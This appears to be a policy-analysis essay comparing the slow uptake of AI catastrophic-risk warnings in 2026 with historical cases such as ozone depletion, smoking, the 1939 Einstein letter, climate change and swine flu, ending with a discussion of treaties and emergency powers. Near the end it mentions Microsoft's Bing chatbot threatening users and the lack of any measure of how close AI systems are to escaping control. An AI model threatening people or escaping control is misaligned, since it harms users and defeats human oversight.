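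Another argument for waiting is that people will have chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints for intervention argument and treat it as one of the three most common objections to the warnings. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) The argument assumes that governments will notice each checkpoint and use it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was as clear a checkpoint as anyone could expect, and the US government responded with a voluntary review. Waiting may be reasonable for a government that has decided in advance what would make it act, but few governments have said what that would be.

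### Whether lack of awareness is the main constraint

Many campaigners think ignorance among officials matters more than the other causes. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argues this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026. The essay estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. On this view, good proposals already exist, and governments ignore them because officials do not believe in the problem.

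The estimate is a guess based on meetings, made by someone who runs an organisation that briefs policymakers, as the essay acknowledges. Some of the supporting figures are firmer. CeSIA searched the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words misses submissions that describe the same danger differently, and a commenter found that about 7 percent raised something like loss of control. The essay also counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months.

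This view is about a small group of officials, who could be less worried than their voters, so it is compatible with polls showing that majorities of the public are worried. The polls give more reason to doubt that a worried public will force officials to act, because legislators can ignore AI at little political risk if voters worry about it but don't vote on it. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres when asked an open-ended question about the most important issue for their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite another poll in which 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living.

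Events in autumn 2026 partly tested the awareness claim. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, far more than 40 members of Congress must have known about the warnings, and the bills introduced since have been stronger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Knowing about the danger does seem to have changed what legislators ask for, but it did not produce a federal law by December, because the president and the House leadership also knew about the warnings and rejected them.

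Lack of awareness therefore explains the delay better in some places than in others. Few people in the UN consultation, or in the British Parliament when ControlAI began its briefings, had considered the danger at all, so telling them about it was an obvious first step. In Washington at the end of 2026, the obstacles were mostly disagreement and rivalry, which will not disappear when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Irwin and colleagues point out that the party won with many different kinds of candidates and little consensus on AI, so a majority could want to act and still fail to agree on a bill.

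## What sped up the uptake of earlier expert warnings

Disagreement, rivalry and lobbying also slowed the response to earlier expert warnings, but some governments acted anyway. The table compares five cases, using US dates for smoking.

| Warning | Experts warned | A national government first acted | A stronger measure followed | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators destroy the ozone layer | 1974 | 1978, US ban on most spray-can uses | 1987, Montreal Protocol | A joint scientific assessment, the ozone hole and DuPont's change of position |
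| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1950 | 1965, US law requiring warnings on packs | 1971, end of US broadcast advertising; local smoking bans from the 1970s | The Surgeon General's report, then evidence of harm to non-smokers |
| Germany might build an atomic bomb | August 1939 | October 1939, US uranium committee | 1942, Manhattan Project | A British study judged a bomb feasible, and the US entered the war |
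| Burning fossil fuels warms the climate | 1965 | 1990, Finland's carbon tax | 1997, Kyoto Protocol; 2015, Paris Agreement | An official expert panel, from 1988 |
| Swine flu might cause a pandemic | February 1976 | March 1976, US decision to vaccinate everyone | October 1976, vaccinations began | Very little, as scientists advised the president directly |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The climate case starts with a scientific report to President Johnson. Starting it in 1979, when the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much warming to expect, would cut the delay from 25 years to 11.

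### Ozone

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a coolant for refrigerators. CFCs are cheap, do not burn and do not poison people, so manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids too. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* quotes a 1973 paper in which he and his colleagues nevertheless saw "no conceivable hazard".

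In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because it is free to react again after destroying each one. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. At a press conference, Molina and Rowland warned that losing 10 percent of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues 2018), and they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans.

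The industry resisted. One trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, which owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs, asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy, reports that DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat.

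Shoppers and rival firms moved faster than regulators. In 1975 the consumer goods company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies did the same and advertised it. Oregon banned CFC sprays that year. Nearly every American company had already switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential uses in 1978. The switch was easy because other propellants cost less.

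Little happened in the eight years after this early success. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the rules to other uses, most people thought the problem was solved. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 7 percent, depending on which report and which later summary one reads. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, because no customer would pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

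In 1984 NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began a joint assessment of the ozone layer with United Nations bodies, the German research ministry and the European Commission. About 150 scientists produced nearly 1,100 pages. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, testified to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that governments that disagreed so widely could not have agreed on a treaty without this shared data. His role meant he knew what the delegations argued about, but he was also making a case for science in public policy.

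In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s, a drop nobody had predicted. Satellites had been measuring the same drop, but their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. NASA turned the data into pictures of a hole over the South Pole. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes the threat as far worse than scientists had forecast.

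Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole mattered. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. UKRI funds the British Antarctic Survey, which discovered the hole, and the estimate rests on guesses about what governments would otherwise have done. Benedick says that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger even though it was not yet a scientific one. These accounts are compatible, since alarm about the hole could have brought governments to negotiate even if their experts did not rely on it as evidence.

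DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs. The company explained in its position statement that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, leaving time for research. That summer, two of its scientists had calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. They could calculate this because the industry had set up a reliable system for reporting its CFC production.

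DuPont also had commercial reasons to support restrictions on CFCs. Losing the spray-can market had left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the skill and money to make them, but nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont's managers expected strict American rules if the company did nothing, and preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors as well.

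On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by about the end of the century. Thirty years of measurements then still showed no clear loss of ozone outside Antarctica. Proof came soon after, when aircraft found chemical traces of chlorine at work inside the Antarctic ozone hole and, in March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too. DuPont, which had a scientist on the panel, announced within a week of the report that it would stop making CFCs altogether, although it and its rival Allied-Signal expected safety tests on their substitutes to take at least five more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and to help poorer countries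 pay for the change.

Peter Haas, whose definition of an epistemic community appeared earlier, studied the case through more than 35 interviews. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) credits a network of atmospheric scientists and officials with influencing the timing and strictness of the rules, mainly by winning over the US government and DuPont, which changed the situation for everyone else. UCLouvain's teaching chart, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the members Haas had in mind, including Molina, Rowland, NASA's Robert Watson and Benedick. If the network includes Benedick, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, its influence on American policy is partly true by definition.

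Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more weight on companies, which had a large say in which limits were realistic because they controlled the technology. The contrast between DuPont and European producers supports him. The Europeans could read the same assessments as DuPont, but they still had their spray-can market and faced no threat of strict rules at home, and they resisted. Benedick's team once found an official European negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Shared science was probably necessary for the treaty, but it did not create support for one by itself.

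### Smoking

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 hospital patients who had lung cancer with 709 similar patients who did not. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 without it. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found the same pattern that year in 684 American cases. Cigarette makers' share prices fell after Wynder's team produced tumours in mice in 1953 by painting them with cigarette tar.

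That December the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. They did fund research, but much of it studied other possible causes of cancer, which gave them a steady supply of findings that made the question look open. A 1969 internal memo from one company described doubt as "our product."

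Tobacco companies could delay action without winning the scientific argument, as long as they kept it going. Any scientific claim leaves something unexplained, and the public cannot easily tell an important gap from a trivial one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", although the evidence was by then fifteen years old.

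Worried smokers could also switch to filter cigarettes, which grew from almost none of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half by 1960. The filters did little to make smoking safer, but they looked like an easy alternative to quitting and gave people a reason to keep smoking.

Official action on smoking began with an assessment by a committee of ten scientists, which the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, set up in 1962. He let health organisations and the tobacco industry strike names from the candidate list, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles and reported on 11 January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. The report surely contributed to this rise, but so did anti-smoking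 messages on television from 1967.

The rules that followed were weak. The Federal Trade Commission wanted health warnings on packs and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on packs only, and barred the commission for several years from requiring one in advertisements. In 1967 the US broadcasting regulator ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give airtime to anti-smoking messages. Smoking per adult fell in each of the next three years. Cigarette advertising on air ended in January 1971, as did most of the anti-smoking messages, and smoking per adult then rose slightly for a while. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that the advertising ban, the most visible federal measure of the period, was not the one that cut smoking.

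Local bans drew on a different argument, that smoke also harmed people nearby. Companies could defend smoking as a free choice as long as it seemed to harm only smokers. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers gathered evidence that it harmed others too, including a 1981 Japanese study of non-smoking women married to smokers. Minnesota restricted smoking in public places in 1975, San Francisco restricted it in workplaces in 1983, and San Luis Obispo, California, banned it in all indoor public places, including bars, in 1990. Campaigners in each city had to persuade only their own council, and could point to other cities whose restaurants had survived smoking restrictions. Shipan and Volden measured this kind of learning.

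The tobacco industry stayed united until 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, settled with several states that were suing for the cost of treating smokers. It later admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over internal papers. The other companies settled in 1998 for more than $200 billion. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in 2022.

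Manufactured doubt explains only part of the delay. British researchers and doctors warned as clearly as the Americans did, but British governments were slow too, partly because they depended on tobacco taxes. Many voters were also addicted to smoking.

### The 1939 letter, climate change and swine flu

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it on 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in person on 11 October. A committee met ten days later and approved $6,000 for experiments.

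The letter is a famous example of experts gaining access to a leader, but the programme then made little progress for almost two years. Roosevelt did not commit serious money until a British study concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. When it became clear in 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing. Szilard had no way to stop the programme that was comparable to the letter he had used to start it. The researchers whose fear of advanced AI led them to found AI companies took a similar path.

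Benedick proposed in 1987 that the United States seek a formal international body to assess climate science, modelled on the ozone work. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988 and reported in 1990 that human emissions would warm the planet. The 1992 United Nations climate convention set no binding emissions targets. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set them for rich countries, but the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent above their 1990 level. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026, according to *How the Montreal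 Protocol Saved the World*.

Maxwell and Briscoe explained in 1997 why climate change is harder to regulate than ozone depletion. A handful of companies stood to gain from the ozone rules, while the costs were spread thinly over everyone who bought a refrigerator. The costs of climate rules fall heavily on coal, oil and the places that depend on them, while the benefits are spread across the world.

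In February 1976 doctors found a new strain of swine flu among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit had died, the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and tests showed that more than 200 recruits had caught it from one another. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

The hurry was partly due to companies making vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. After that, they could not have started again for months. This was a good reason to make the vaccine quickly, but a weaker reason to inject people with it. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but officials thought that distributing it would then take too long.

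More than 40 million people had the injection in ten weeks, but swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can paralyse or kill, and in December officials stopped the programme. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review commissioned by the next health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg blamed experts who were too confident in theories built on little evidence. They also criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for not planning when to reconsider.

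The people who ran the programme have defended it. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating people on the evidence from Fort Dix alone deserves serious question. David Sencer directed the government's disease control centre in 1976 and lost his job over the programme. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had predicted a pandemic in the *New York Times* and helped to develop the vaccine, maintains in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that his advice rested on the best science then available.

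### Which interventions recur

Five conditions turn up in more than one of these cases.

| | Ozone | Smoking | Bomb | Climate | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official assessment | International, from 1984 | National, 1964 | British, 1941 | International, from 1988 | A few weeks of committee meetings |
| Visible measurement of harm | Ozone hole | Hospital statistics | None | Gradual warming | Sick soldiers |
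| Affordable alternative | Yes for sprays, expected for the rest | No | Does not apply | Not until the 2010s | Does not apply |
| Divided industry | 1975 and 1986 | 1996 | Does not apply | Partly | Does not apply |
| Direct access to leaders | Through officials | Through the Surgeon General | Yes | Occasional | Yes |

The best evidence is for the effect of affordable alternatives, because the ozone case allows a comparison. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans, where substitutes were cheap, within four years of the first scientific warning, but took another decade to set comparable limits on the same chemicals in refrigerators. Methyl bromide, a farm pesticide, was later harder to phase out under the ozone treaty because American strawberry growers had no substitute they thought was as good, and their government won exemptions for them. Similarly, electricity from new solar plants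 became about 90 percent cheaper after 2010, and countries then built far more solar capacity than their climate treaty promises required. But the alternative need not already exist, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol when industry had said only that it could develop one within about five years.

Official assessments clearly help settle what people believe, as the Gallup figures on smoking suggest, but they lead to rules much less reliably. The IPCC is larger and more thorough than the ozone panels were, yet it has had much less effect on policy. The ozone panels worked for a treaty that governments expected to revise, so new findings could lead to changes in it. This fits the randomised trials with policymakers, in which evidence changed what Brazilian mayors did when the measure was cheap and within their power.

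The evidence that visible measurements speed up the uptake of warnings comes mostly from the ozone hole. Climate scientists have had a clear and steadily rising graph of carbon dioxide since 1958, but it did not have the same effect, perhaps because it shows the cause and not the damage. Someone also has to make the measurements. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage to the ozone layer in the late 1950s, some twenty years before Molina and Rowland's warning.

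Industry was divided at the turning points for both ozone and smoking, but a company usually switches sides when it already expects to lose. DuPont expected American regulation, and Liggett was a small company facing lawsuits it could not afford. A split may therefore be as much a sign that rules are coming as a cause of them. It still matters, because a company that has switched sides can tell legislators that its rivals' objections are exaggerated.

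Direct access to leaders produced by far the fastest responses, within about ten weeks of the Einstein letter and six weeks of the discovery at Fort Dix. In both cases the leader could order or fund the first step almost alone. Access did not make the warnings correct, however, and the feared event did not happen in either case.

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that often arrived together. Between 1984 and 1986, ozone policy gained a scientific assessment, an image of the ozone hole, a threat of regulation and the support of a company that had opposed controls, and any of these could have sped up the uptake of the warnings.

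### The warnings that people forget

People who compare AI with ozone or tobacco usually choose warnings that proved right. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unlabelled quotations calling for more evidence and invite readers to guess which came from the recent debate on AI. The arguments sound alike, but this is weak evidence about whether the danger from AI is real, because somebody resisting a false alarm would use the same words.

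An industry attack on a warning is not evidence that the warning is right if industry attacks correct and mistaken warnings equally often. Suppose scientists issue 100 alarming warnings, 10 of which prove right, and industry attacks 90 percent of each kind. It then attacks 9 correct warnings and 81 mistaken ones, so 10 percent of the attacked warnings are right, the same share as among all 100. A historian who studies only the 10 correct warnings would find that industry attacked nine of them, and might wrongly conclude that an attack is a sign of truth.

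Mistaken warnings are harder to find because few people write histories of disasters that did not happen. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. His warning was vivid, widely read and came from an expert, but it is seldom discussed alongside Molina and Rowland's.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, examines 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a risk that was not real. Hansen and Tickner concluded that only four were false alarms, including swine flu. About a third of the others were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. They argue that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

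Hansen and Tickner's result is useful against people who say that needless regulation is common, since most of the critics' own examples did not qualify as false alarms. But it does not show that 84 warnings in 88 are right. Their list began with complaints about regulation, so it leaves out warnings that everyone ignored and later forgot. They also counted a case as false only if a government had acted and the evidence of safety was strong. The scare over vaccines and autism was not counted, because no government had restricted the vaccine.

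Preventing a harm can also make the warning about it look mistaken. If governments had phased out CFCs in 1975, there might have been no ozone hole, and some people would now list the ozone scare among the false alarms.

Researchers therefore can't use the history of warnings to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. They can learn more from it about what makes governments act, but only if they include cases such as climate change, where several of the supposed causes were present and governments still responded slowly.

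### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026

AI experts have had easy access to leaders since 2023, and company heads have had even easier access. There is also an official assessment, the International AI Safety Report, but it resembles the IPCC's reports more than those of the ozone panels, because no treaty or law depends on its findings.

The visible measurement that sped up earlier warnings is only partly in place for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face gave the public an event it could picture, as the ozone hole did. But there is no agreed measure of how close AI systems are to escaping control, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies. Casper and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the causes. Their main argument is that waiting for strong evidence before regulating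 makes that evidence harder to get, so the first rules should be ones that produce it. The ozone case supports this, since DuPont's scientists reached their conclusion in 1986 using production figures that the industry had agreed to report. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois now require are a modest version of such reporting.

The tobacco comparison fits AI less well than campaigners suggest. Casper and colleagues show that a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had company ties. But tobacco executives publicly denied a danger that their own scientists accepted in private, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that their product might cause human extinction. They have mostly resisted regulation in other ways, such as lobbying over particular clauses and warning about China.

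The AI industry is already divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI's president funding opposite sides in the midterm campaigns. Critics say that companies which support rules want to shut out smaller rivals. People made the same accusation over ozone, claiming that chemical companies had invented the problem to sell patented substitutes. DuPont did expect to profit, but CFCs were still destroying ozone, so a company's interest in a rule is poor evidence against the danger. Maxwell and Briscoe called alliances between environmentalists and such companies "the green and the greedy". Anthropic lacks DuPont's incentive, though. DuPont could sell a more expensive product once governments banned the old one, while a ban on more capable AI would stop Anthropic from selling what its investors are paying for.

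A cheap substitute is the condition with the best historical evidence, and it is also the one most clearly missing for advanced AI. Customers are buying capability, so there is no cheap substitute for a more capable system. Audits and incident reports don't need a substitute, so they can spread as warnings on cigarette packs did. A ban on superintelligence faces a problem closer to that of climate change, unless companies find that narrower systems can do most of the profitable work.

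Advocates of an AI treaty still cite the Montreal Protocol. Only 24 countries originally signed it, and it took until 2009 for every country to ratify. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode on what the ozone agreement means for AI, instead describes all 198 members of the United Nations signing within two years of the discovery of the ozone hole. The actual history is more encouraging for AI because it shows that a treaty can start small. The first signatories made and used most of the world's CFCs, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

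Baxter, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, thinks that advanced computing hardware could play the part that CFCs played in the Montreal Protocol, since it is physical, expensive and made in few places. A treaty could then cap the size of training runs. The supply of chips is concentrated, but the United States and China would both have to agree, and neither has a company like DuPont that would gain from a treaty. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, who proposes such a treaty, argues that Montreal and the weapons treaties show that governments have done similar things before, but do not make a ban on superintelligence a normal request.

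*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that proposals for such agreements more often borrow from nuclear weapons. It also identifies cautionary lessons in what would not work for AI. Campaigners should remember the 1939 letter, because warning a president about what a rival might build is an effective way to get attention, but the president may respond by building it first.

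Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials in the swine flu case for treating the production and injection of the vaccine as a single decision. The SAFE AI Act would keep the equivalent decisions separate by creating emergency powers to halt a dangerous model, which a government could prepare now and decide later whether to use. The objection that defeated the vaccine stockpile also applies here. The powers are worth having only if officials learn of the danger in time, and at present they would probably hear of it from the company concerned.
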